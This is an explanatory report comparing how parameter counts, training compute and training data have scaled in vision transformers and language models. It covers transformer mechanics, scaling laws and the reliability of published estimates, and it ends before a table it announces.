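# Training data and parameter counts in vision transformers and language models: how the two have scaled, and what the comparison implies for forecasts

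## What are vision transformers and language models, and how is their size measured?

Language models and vision transformers are both neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure tunes on examples. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. A vision transformer takes in an image as a sequence of small square patches, usually to recognise what the image shows. Both use the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, making as few changes as they could and taking two of their three model sizes directly from BERT, an earlier text model. Language models have since grown far larger than vision transformers, but their working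 parts are still similar enough to measure both in the same way.

### A sentence and an image on their way through a transformer

Tokens are the units of a transformer's input. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. "The cat sat on the mat" is six tokens, while rarer words break into several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

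GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is an example of a model that processes text. It first replaces each of the six tokens with a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The six vectors then pass through 96 layers, each of which does two things to them.

The layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. It computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "sat" with the keys of the tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted sum of the values to update the vector for "sat". If the weights were 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "sat" itself and 0.1 for "The", most of the incoming information would come from "cat". The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys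 and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately.

At the end, GPT-3 converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary being the next one. At the fifth position, after "The cat sat on the", a good model assigns "mat" a fairly high probability. A mask stops each position from attending to later ones, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

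ViT-Huge, the largest model from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, which gives 256 tokens. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers in total. A learned matrix converts these into a vector of 1,280 numbers, and the model also adds a position vector. The position vectors initially carry no information about which patches lie above or beside each other, so the model has to learn the layout from examples. The layers then work as they do in GPT-3, except that there is no mask, so every patch can attend to every other.

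To classify the whole image, Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra "class" token in front of the patches, making 257 tokens in all, and read the category from its final vector. Other designs, such as the one in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), pool the patch vectors instead. The number of tokens per image depends on the patch size and image resolution, which the designer chooses. The same photograph would give 196 patch tokens with 16-pixel patches, and a 518-pixel version would give 1,369 with 14-pixel patches. In a name such as ViT-H/14, the letter gives the model's size and the number gives the side of a patch in pixels.

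### Parameters, total and active

The adjustable numbers are the parameters, and their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Nearly all of them sit in the matrices of the layers. If the vectors have width w, attention needs four matrices of w × w numbers, and the feed-forward network, which normally widens the vector fourfold and narrows it again, needs two of w × 4w. That makes 12w² per layer, the formula that Kaplan and colleagues use for language models. It works just as well for vision transformers, including ViT-22B, which Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, describe:

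| Model | Input | Layers | Width | 12 × layers × width² | Reported parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | images | 32 | 1,280 | 629 million | 632 million |
| ViT-22B | images | 48 | 6,144 | 21.74 billion | 21.74 billion |
| GPT-3 | text | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 billion | 174.6 billion |

The small remainder of GPT-3's parameters is mostly the table that converts tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues leave such tables out of N because the relation between size and performance was cleaner without them. Excluding them makes little difference for large models but can matter for small ones.

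All three models in the table are dense, meaning that every parameter in their layers takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest language models instead use a mixture-of-experts design. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that this design replaces the single feed-forward network with a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses a gating function to send each token to a few of them. The size of such a model can be measured by its total parameters or by its active parameters, which are those that take part in processing any one token.

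A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active, because each token goes to only 16 of its 896 experts, as its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), explains. *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that all the experts have to stay in memory, even the inactive ones. The total therefore indicates how much hardware a model occupies, while the active count indicates how much arithmetic it does per token. Comparisons between language models and vision transformers depend heavily on which count is used. Kimi K3 is about 130 times the size of ViT-22B by total parameters, and about 5 times by active ones.

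### Encoders and generators

People use "vision transformer" for two kinds of model that do different jobs. An image encoder, such as ViT-Huge or ViT-22B, turns an image into features, which are vectors that a classifier or another model can use. Encoders can also be part of larger systems. The *Kimi K3* model card, for example, lists a 401-million-parameter image encoder as part of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that accepts images.

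Image GPT (2020), an early image generator, shrinks an image, reduces its colours and then treats each pixel as a token, much as GPT-3 treats pieces of text. Most later image and video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, and many use a transformer to do this. A generator has to produce detail that an encoder can discard, so there is no reason to expect the two to need the same number of parameters. A list of "the largest vision transformers" that includes both will show jumps in size that come only from switching between encoders and generators. From here on, "vision transformer" on its own means an encoder.

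### Four ways of training

Training starts from random parameters. The model makes predictions, a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are, and the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The source of the correct answers differs between models.

Vision transformers can learn from images labelled with categories. Djolonga and colleagues trained ViT-22B on about 4 billion images to predict which of some 30,000 labels apply to each. A semi-automatic process assigned most of the labels, so the data count as weakly labelled, and some labels are wrong. The model went through the collection about three times, so unique images (about 4 billion) have to be counted separately from images seen (roughly 11.6 billion, from 177,000 training steps of about 65,000 images each).

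Language models are trained to predict the next token in a text. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next, so no one needs to label the data. If GPT-3 gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 and the text continues with "mat", the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. A stretch of 256 text tokens yields about 256 predictions to learn from, whereas a photograph of 256 tokens with category labels yields one set of labels for the whole picture.

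A third source is the captions that accompany images on the web. The model learns to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption, and dissimilar vectors for an image and a caption from a different image. The best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP (2021), trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Djolonga and colleagues used a variant in which they kept ViT-22B frozen and trained only a text transformer, for a million steps of about 32,000 image-caption pairs each. The combined model can classify images without further training by comparing a photograph with the names of the candidate categories and picking the closest match. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, it classified 85.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 76.2 percent for CLIP.

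Finally, a model can learn from images alone, without labels or captions. Image GPT did so by learning to generate pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that a classifier using its features reached at most 72 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while their own ViT-Huge, trained on 303 million labelled images, reached 88.55 percent. The two models differ in many ways besides the labels, so the gap does not measure the value of labels. Other methods, such as DINO, train an encoder to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Researchers call all such training self-supervised, a term that also covers next-token prediction.

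### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It depends on the amount of training data as well as the parameter count. Training a dense transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6 operations per parameter per token.

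GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 3.14 × 10²³. This agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because OpenAI used the same rule with the unrounded parameter count. The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total in models of this type.

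ViT-22B makes a more interesting case. Its 11.6 billion images seen, at 256 tokens each, come to about 3 trillion tokens, and 6ND then gives about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. By this estimate ViT-22B took somewhat more compute than GPT-3, with an eighth of the parameters. (Whether a patch and a piece of a word deserve to count as equal units of data is another matter. For arithmetic they are equal.)

In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) states this convention in its estimates for current open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 31 times that of GPT-3. Using its total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would make the estimate about 33 times too high.

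The rule also covers only training on a fixed body of data. Many language models later go through reinforcement learning, in which they must first generate text and then learn from how it is scored. For that stage, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each generated token, or 10 if a second copy of the model serves as a reference.

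### Power laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or error to its parameters, its data or its compute. Most are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. For data the usual form is

L = a·D^(−b) + c

where b is the exponent and c the irreducible loss, the level at which the curve flattens out however much data one adds. The part above c is the reducible loss. Suppose b is 0.1. Ten times the data then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about 21 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 21 percent again. With a reducible loss of 1 at the start and an irreducible loss of 2, the numbers run as follows:

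| Data | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10× | 0.79 | 2.79 |
| 100× | 0.63 | 2.63 |
| 1,000× | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Halving the reducible loss thus takes about a thousand times as much data. With an exponent of 0.2 it would take about 32 times as much, so small differences in the exponent greatly change the result of a long extrapolation.

An exponent of 0.1 is realistic for text. Kaplan and colleagues found exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for compute. At 0.076, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Their formulas omit c because they saw no flattening in the range they tested, though they noted that the loss would have to flatten before it reached zero. It can't reach zero because a text can often continue in several ways, and no amount of training makes the next word certain.

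Zhai and colleagues did need the constant for vision transformers. They fitted the same form with compute in place of data, and with the share of ImageNet photographs that a model gets wrong in place of the loss used for text. This error rate also has a floor, since some photographs show two things and some labels are mistaken. But error rate and text loss are different kinds of quantity, so an exponent of 0.1 for both would not mean that the two kinds of model improve equally fast.

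## How have parameter counts grown in each family?

Most of the difference in size between language models and vision transformers arose before vision transformers existed. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, a 1,500-fold increase in under two years. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the vision transformer five months later, their largest version, ViT-Huge, had 632 million parameters. Image encoders then grew faster than dense language models for a little over two years, until Google's ViT-22B in February 2023. The best-known encoders since then have been smaller, while the total parameter counts of language models have risen again.

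### The models in order of date

The table lists prominent published models of both families, together with two large generators. In the dense models, all parameters are active.

| Date | Model | Kind | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | language | 117 million | all |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | language | 1.5 billion | all |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | language | 175 billion | all |
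| October 2020 | ViT-Huge | encoder | 632 million | all |
| June 2021 | ViT-G | encoder | 1.8 billion | all |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | language | 540 billion | all |
| September 2022 | ViT-e | encoder | 3.9 billion | all |
| February 2023 | ViT-22B | encoder | 21.7 billion | all |
| 2024 | EVA-CLIP-18B | encoder | 18 billion | all |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | language | 405 billion | all |
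| October 2024 | Movie Gen Video (Meta) | generator | 30 billion | all |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | language | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| August 2025 | DINOv3 (Meta) | encoder | 7 billion | all |
| September 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | generator | 80 billion | 13 billion |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | language | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | language, accepts images | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

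The encoders grew in uneven steps. ViT-G had about three times the parameters of ViT-Huge, and ViT-e about twice those of ViT-G. ViT-22B came five months after ViT-e and had 5.5 times as many. The extra parameters came from greater width, according to the dimensions that Djolonga and colleagues list. ViT-22B has fewer layers than ViT-e (48 against 56), but its vectors are 3.4 times as wide (6,144 numbers against 1,792), and the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width. ViT-e was already large for its width because its feed-forward network widens the vectors 8.6-fold instead of the usual fourfold. If it had followed the usual proportions, the increase from ViT-e to ViT-22B would have been tenfold.

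EVA-CLIP-18B came close to ViT-22B in size. Mohan, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *GoldiCLIP*, put it at 18 billion parameters for the whole model, including its text encoder. DINOv3 is the largest encoder in the table trained without labels or captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, gave it 7 billion parameters, then trained smaller models to imitate it because the full model takes so much hardware to run. One of these is a ViT-Large, which has about 300 million parameters.

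In August 2025, Siméoni and colleagues still described ViT-22B as the culmination of scaling vision transformers on labelled images. A company may have trained a larger encoder for its own products without publishing it. The ratios below treat ViT-22B as the largest and would shrink if a larger one were disclosed.

Among the dense language models in the table, PaLM, from April 2022, has the most parameters. Llama 3.1, released more than two years later, has a quarter fewer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have far more in total than PaLM, but all three are mixture-of-experts models. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October 2026. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had already passed a trillion total parameters in January 2021.

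### How many times larger?

Dividing the largest language model in the table by the largest encoder gives these ratios:

| Date | Language model | Encoder | Ratio by total parameters | Ratio by active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | GPT-3 | ViT-Huge | 277 | 277 |
| End of 2022 | PaLM | ViT-e | 138 | 138 |
| March 2023 | PaLM | ViT-22B | 25 | 25 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | ViT-22B | 46 | 1.5 |
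| December 2026 | Kimi K3 | ViT-22B | 129 | 4.8 |

The ratio of parameters in the largest language models to those in the largest vision transformers was highest when vision transformers were new. It fell to 25 by early 2023, mostly because of ViT-22B. Without that model, PaLM would still have had 138 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer.

Since 2023, language models' total parameter counts have diverged from the number of parameters they apply to each token. Kimi K3 has five times as many parameters as PaLM but applies only a fifth as many to each token. The language-to-vision ratio of total parameters has therefore climbed back to about half its 2020 value, while Kimi K3 does only about five times as much arithmetic per token as ViT-22B.

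Including early mixture-of-experts models would change the row for 2022. Djolonga and colleagues point out that by then the largest sparse language models had more than a trillion parameters, while the largest sparse vision model had 15 billion. The ratio was therefore at least 67, about half the ratio for dense models.

### What the record looked like in 2022

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) measured the growth of both fields a few months before ViT-22B appeared. The dataset covers parameter counts for 238 notable models from the 1950s onwards. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a relevant benchmark, was historically important or was used in an important context. Nearly half of the models predate 2018, so the data cover much more than transformers.

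Before 2018, model size doubled about every 39 months, at similar rates in every field. From 2018 to 2022, it doubled about every four months. Language models drove much of this acceleration, while vision models grew more slowly than language models but faster than game-playing systems.

A single trend fitted the later period poorly (R² = 0.31). Villalobos and colleagues thought that splitting the models into two groups described it better, though they warned that splitting so few models risked overfitting. Models below 20 billion parameters doubled in size about every eight months, while those above 70 billion had no measurable trend. Almost no models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, which is the "parameter gap" of the paper's title, and no vision model was above that gap.

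To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they simulated 10,000 datasets with steady exponential growth and random scatter. They estimated that a gap this wide would appear by chance about 1 time in 100,000. The probability was 2 percent for language models alone, only 12 of which lay above the gap. That is much weaker evidence, and nearly all of the gap was in language models.

One possible cause was hardware. A single processor of the time could hold about 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and a server with 8 or 16 processors could hold about 20 billion. Training a larger model meant splitting it across servers. This took considerable engineering but worked better for larger models, so there was little reason to stop at 30 billion. However, practitioners consulted by Villalobos and colleagues did not mention this limit as a major factor in their decisions.

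They favoured a different explanation, that GPT-3 had changed what counted as competitive. It was ten times the size of any earlier language model, so a developer who wanted to beat it had to build something at least as large or find a better method. Most of the smaller models released after GPT-3 had other purposes, such as Japanese dialogue or tests of new training techniques. They acknowledged that this explanation also has a weakness, because Word2Vec, a 2013 system for turning words into vectors, was a jump of similar size and left no gap.

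Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it did. LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B appeared in early 2023, and Yi-34B later that year. ViT-22B is just above the gap's lower edge. The rapid overall growth did not last. Four more years at that rate would have increased parameter counts several thousandfold, but Kimi K3 is only about 1.4 times as large as the biggest model in the 2022 data. The largest parameter counts reflect a few decisions by a few developers, and a line fitted to four years of them predicted the next four poorly.

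### Image and video generators

Some image and video generators are now larger than the encoder ViT-22B. Movie Gen Video, a transformer that generates video from text, has 30 billion parameters, and HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion in total. Counting HunyuanImage 3.0 as a vision model narrows the gap with language models. Kimi K2 is about 12 times as large as HunyuanImage 3.0 and Kimi K3 is 35 times as large, whereas they are 46 and 129 times as large as ViT-22B.

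How far this narrows the gap depends on where the parameters came from. Tencent built HunyuanImage 3.0 by extending a mixture-of-experts language model it had already trained to produce images as well, so the image model's size is largely that of a language model. Movie Gen Video is better evidence that a dedicated visual model can use tens of billions of parameters. But generation is more demanding than encoding, so this result does not show that a 30-billion-parameter encoder would be worth training.

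### Encoders inside multimodal models

Vision transformers are now often used as components of models that also read and write text. One of Google's early models of this kind, PaLI (2022), joined the 4-billion-parameter ViT-e to a 13-billion-parameter text model, so the vision transformer had nearly a quarter of the total parameters. Its successor, PaLI-X (2023), joined ViT-22B to a 32-billion-parameter text model, which raised the share to about 40 percent.

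Other developers chose much smaller encoders. LLaVA-OneVision (2024), an open model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model, uses a version of the SigLIP encoder with about 400 million parameters. The encoder in Kimi K3 has 401 million parameters, fewer than ViT-Huge had in 2020. It accounts for about 0.01 percent of the model's total parameters and 0.4 percent of its active ones.

These shares understate how much of the model works on images. The encoder's vectors enter the language model as tokens and pass through the same layers as text, so when Kimi K3 answers a question about a photograph, nearly all the parameters involved are in the language model. Improvements in those shared layers can make such a model better at visual tasks even if the encoder does not grow. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the sizes of their encoders, and some of these models may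 not have a separate encoder.

### Training compute

Parameter counts don't reflect how long a model trained. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, compared the two fields by training compute, using data up to September 2025. It found that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts before 2020, but that language models then used increasingly more. Standalone vision models never caught up, and the largest models became multimodal.

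The underlying estimates make it possible to follow this year by year. Each row below gives the largest model so far in Epoch AI's "language" and "vision" series:

| End of | Language (FLOP) | Vision (FLOP) | Language ÷ vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RNN LM, 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner, 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.09 |
| 2015 | SNM-skip, 3.0 × 10²⁰ | Inception v3, 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
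| 2018 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10²¹ | ResNeXt-101 32x48d, 8.7 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10²² | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | 12 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B, 2.0 × 10²⁴ | ViT-G, 5.8 × 10²² | 34 |
| 2022 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | CoCa, 7.3 × 10²² | 37 |
| 2023 | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10²⁵ | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | 53 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | LLaVA-OneVision 72B, 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 13 |

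Before 2020, vision and language models were only roughly equal in scale. Vision was ahead by about a factor of ten in 2012, when neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests, and the lead changed more than once after that. Most of these early systems were not transformers. GPT-3 ended the rough parity by using about ten times the compute of any earlier vision model. Language models kept most of that lead and added to it.

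The apparent recovery of vision in 2024 comes from how Epoch AI classifies models. It counts LLaVA-OneVision as a vision model, but its developers built it on a finished language model, Qwen2-72B. Epoch AI lists 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both, so practically all of LLaVA-OneVision's compute went into learning text. Without it, the largest vision entry is Movie Gen Video at 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the language-to-vision compute ratio is 24. If generators are also excluded, ViT-22B is still the largest, and the ratio is 200.

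Other models are classified just as loosely. CLIP is in a third series, for models of both language and vision, but SigLIP and CoCa, which were also trained on images paired with text, are listed under vision. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts images, is listed under language.

That third series has contained the largest models since GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of that year, its largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had five times the estimated compute of the largest model classified as language. By July 2025, Grok 4 had reached an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Developers moved vision research into models whose compute they can't divide neatly between images and text, so it did not fall behind in every sense.

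Compute has also grown much faster than size. Llama 3.1 405B has three quarters of PaLM's parameters but used about 15 times as much compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 2.5 × 10²⁴). By the 6ND rule, it trained on roughly 20 times as many tokens. A chart of parameter counts would show language models shrinking between 2022 and 2024, while developers were using far more compute to train them.

### How reliable are the figures?

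Anyone can check the size of a model whose weights are public. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues noted that even unstated parameter counts were usually easy to work out from the published design, and that compute was harder to estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders have to guess both parameter counts and compute. One of those models could well be larger than Kimi K3.

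Epoch AI takes compute figures from publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates them from the model's design and training data, or from the hardware and the length of training. For some closed models it has only partial information, such as benchmark scores or leaks. The records in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) therefore come with error bands. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30.

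Compute estimates can be off by a factor of two even for a well-documented model. Epoch AI lists 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for ViT-22B, half of what the 6ND rule gives. The training speed that Djolonga and colleagues report supports the higher figure. Each processor handled 1,150 tokens per second, which at 6 operations per parameter per token comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They report that this was 54.9 percent of the hardware's peak, which implies a peak of 2.73 × 10¹⁴, close to the 2.75 × 10¹⁴ in Google's specification for the chip. Using the higher figure lowers the ratio for 2023 from 53 to 26.

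Errors of this kind matter most where the two fields were close. If the 2019 estimates for T5-11B and Noisy Student were each off by up to a factor of 3 in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.14 and 11, which is too wide a range to say which field led that year. The later gap is much more certain. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 40 times as much compute as the higher figure for ViT-22B.

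Some common ways of guessing closed models' parameter counts no longer work, including extrapolating from earlier models in the series. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-1, GPT-3 about 160 times that of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article on the AI news site Transformer, another such increase would have taken GPT-5 to at least 10²⁷ FLOP, but GPT-5 reversed the trend.

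Benchmark scores are not a safe guide to the scale of pretraining either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the losses that Anthropic's models reached in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his comparison of such losses with scores on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so ranking the models' pretraining scale by score would wrongly put GPT-4.5 below o3.

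Kaplan also writes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov adds in a reply that the very largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

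The disclosure is not enough to determine how wrong any particular estimate was. Epoch AI's figures for Claude models up to February 2025 are all below 10²⁶ FLOP anyway, the highest being 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the disclosure does show that some frontier models in 2026 used less than half the 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

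## How much data has each been trained on, and can images and text be counted in one unit?

In 2012, the standard dataset for image recognition had 1.28 million photographs. By 2025, Google had trained models on 100 billion images. Text corpora grew from about a billion words for the first GPT model in 2018 to 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025. No single unit makes the two kinds of data fully comparable. In training, ViT-22B processed about a twentieth as many images as GPT-3 processed words, but ten times as many tokens and more than a thousand times as many bytes. Tokens are the right unit for calculating training compute, but they don't measure how much a model could learn from its data.

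### Image datasets

People checked ImageNet's labels, which limited its size. For years few researchers needed anything larger, because they compared their methods on the same fixed datasets. In Epoch AI's 2022 database of notable models, about a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used ImageNet or MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

Two changes made much larger datasets possible. Google used a semi-automatic process to label its JFT collections, and other developers used the captions that already accompany images on the web.

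| Dataset | Year | Images | What the model learns to predict or match | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2012 | 1.28 million | labels checked by people | public |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 303 million | weak labels | Google |
| CLIP's dataset | 2021 | 400 million | captions | OpenAI |
| JFT-3B | 2021 | nearly 3 billion | weak labels | Google |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | captions | public |
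| WebLI | 2022 | 10 billion | captions | Google |
| JFT, extended | 2023 | about 4 billion | weak labels | Google |
| WebLI, extended | 2025 | 100 billion | captions | Google |

The years show when each dataset came into prominent use. The largest captioned dataset is about 25 times the size of the largest labelled one.

Developers do not always train a model on all the data they collect. Google assembled the first version of WebLI for PaLI, which joined ViT-e to a text model, but trained PaLI on only a filtered part of the collection. Epoch AI therefore lists only 1.6 billion data points for PaLI.

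Models also usually see the same image several times. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, trained SoViT-400m, an encoder whose proportions they had chosen to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They compared it with ViT-g, an older encoder with more than twice as many parameters. The two models and ViT-22B differ in how often they went through their data:

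| Model | Unique images available | Images seen | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g | 3 billion | 16 billion | 5 |
| SoViT-400m | 3 billion | 40 billion | 13 |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 11.6 billion | 3 |

ViT-22B was trained on the most unique images of the three but the fewest in total, counting repeats. Whether one of these models "used more data" than another could therefore depend on which count is used.

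### Text corpora

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a methods document from Epoch AI, adds up the parts of the full corpus and gets 499 billion, so training covered about 0.6 of a pass on average. OpenAI went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as the much larger GPT-3. Meta used 2 trillion for Llama 2 in 2023 and about 16 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Alibaba reached 36 trillion with Qwen3 in April 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, trained on 33 trillion. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish these figures.

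Epoch AI's list has one much larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI has said only that the corpus contained trillions of tokens. Dividing the listed compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by six times the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion. The entry therefore seems to have been calculated from the compute estimate, and it is weak evidence that anyone has trained on a corpus that large.

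The same list mixes words and tokens. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, but the list gives 1.5 trillion for the smaller version and 2.0 trillion for the larger. The lower figure equals 2 trillion tokens converted to words at 0.75 words per token, the rate that *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* gives for English. An error of a third hardly affects a trend that covers seven orders of magnitude, but it matters when comparing two models.

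### How fast have datasets grown?

In 2022, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the datasets of notable models, counting unique images for vision and unique words for language. It expressed growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year:

| Field | Models | Orders of magnitude per year (95% interval) | Growth per year (95% interval) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 55 | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.11) | 1.23× (1.20 to 1.29) | 8× |
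| Language | 79 | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.28) | 1.66× (1.51 to 1.91) | 160× |

More recent figures for language are much higher. Epoch AI now estimates growth at 3.7 times a year. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's data, says that datasets for large language models have tripled in size each year since 2010.

Much of the difference comes from which models each fit includes. The 2022 language trend started around 1990, so it included two decades of slow growth. A fit that starts in 2010 leaves those decades out, and one that runs to 2025 includes the rise from about a trillion tokens to tens of trillions.

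The newer list also contains more small models from the middle of the period. In the 2022 data, almost every notable language model after 2016 had trained on more than 100 million words. The newer list has 20 models from 2017 to 2020 that trained on two million words or fewer, many of them academic systems that competed on small standard texts. Such models had disappeared from the list by 2024. As a result, the median rises from 2 million words in 2017 to 7.6 trillion in 2024, or almost ninefold a year.

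The largest datasets grew far more slowly than 3.7 times a year. Google's translation system GNMT already had 390 billion words of training data in September 2016, by Epoch AI's count. The largest language entry eight years later, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had 18 trillion, a 46-fold increase, or about 1.6 times a year. The rate depends on the starting point, since going from GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion gives about 2.6 times a year. The 3.7 figure mostly reflects typical notable models catching up with the largest.

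Growth of 3.7 times a year is therefore too high for a forecast of the largest training runs. At that rate, the record would have risen from 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 to more than 130 trillion a year later, and no developer has announced a corpus close to that size.

The 2022 rate for vision has the opposite problem, because many researchers kept using ImageNet. The largest labelled datasets grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between JFT-300M in 2017 and the 4-billion-image JFT in 2023. If captioned images are included, the factor is about 2.1 a year, from JFT-300M to the 100-billion-image WebLI. So the largest image datasets have grown roughly as fast as the largest text corpora, even though the typical vision dataset grew much more slowly than the typical text corpus.

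### Why is there no common unit?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* measures image datasets in images, language datasets in words and captioning datasets in captions. It counts each item once, no matter how many times the model trains on it. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* warns that these counts can be compared directly only within one field.

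ViT-22B and GPT-3 show how much depends on the choice. The table compares everything each model saw in training, with repeats:

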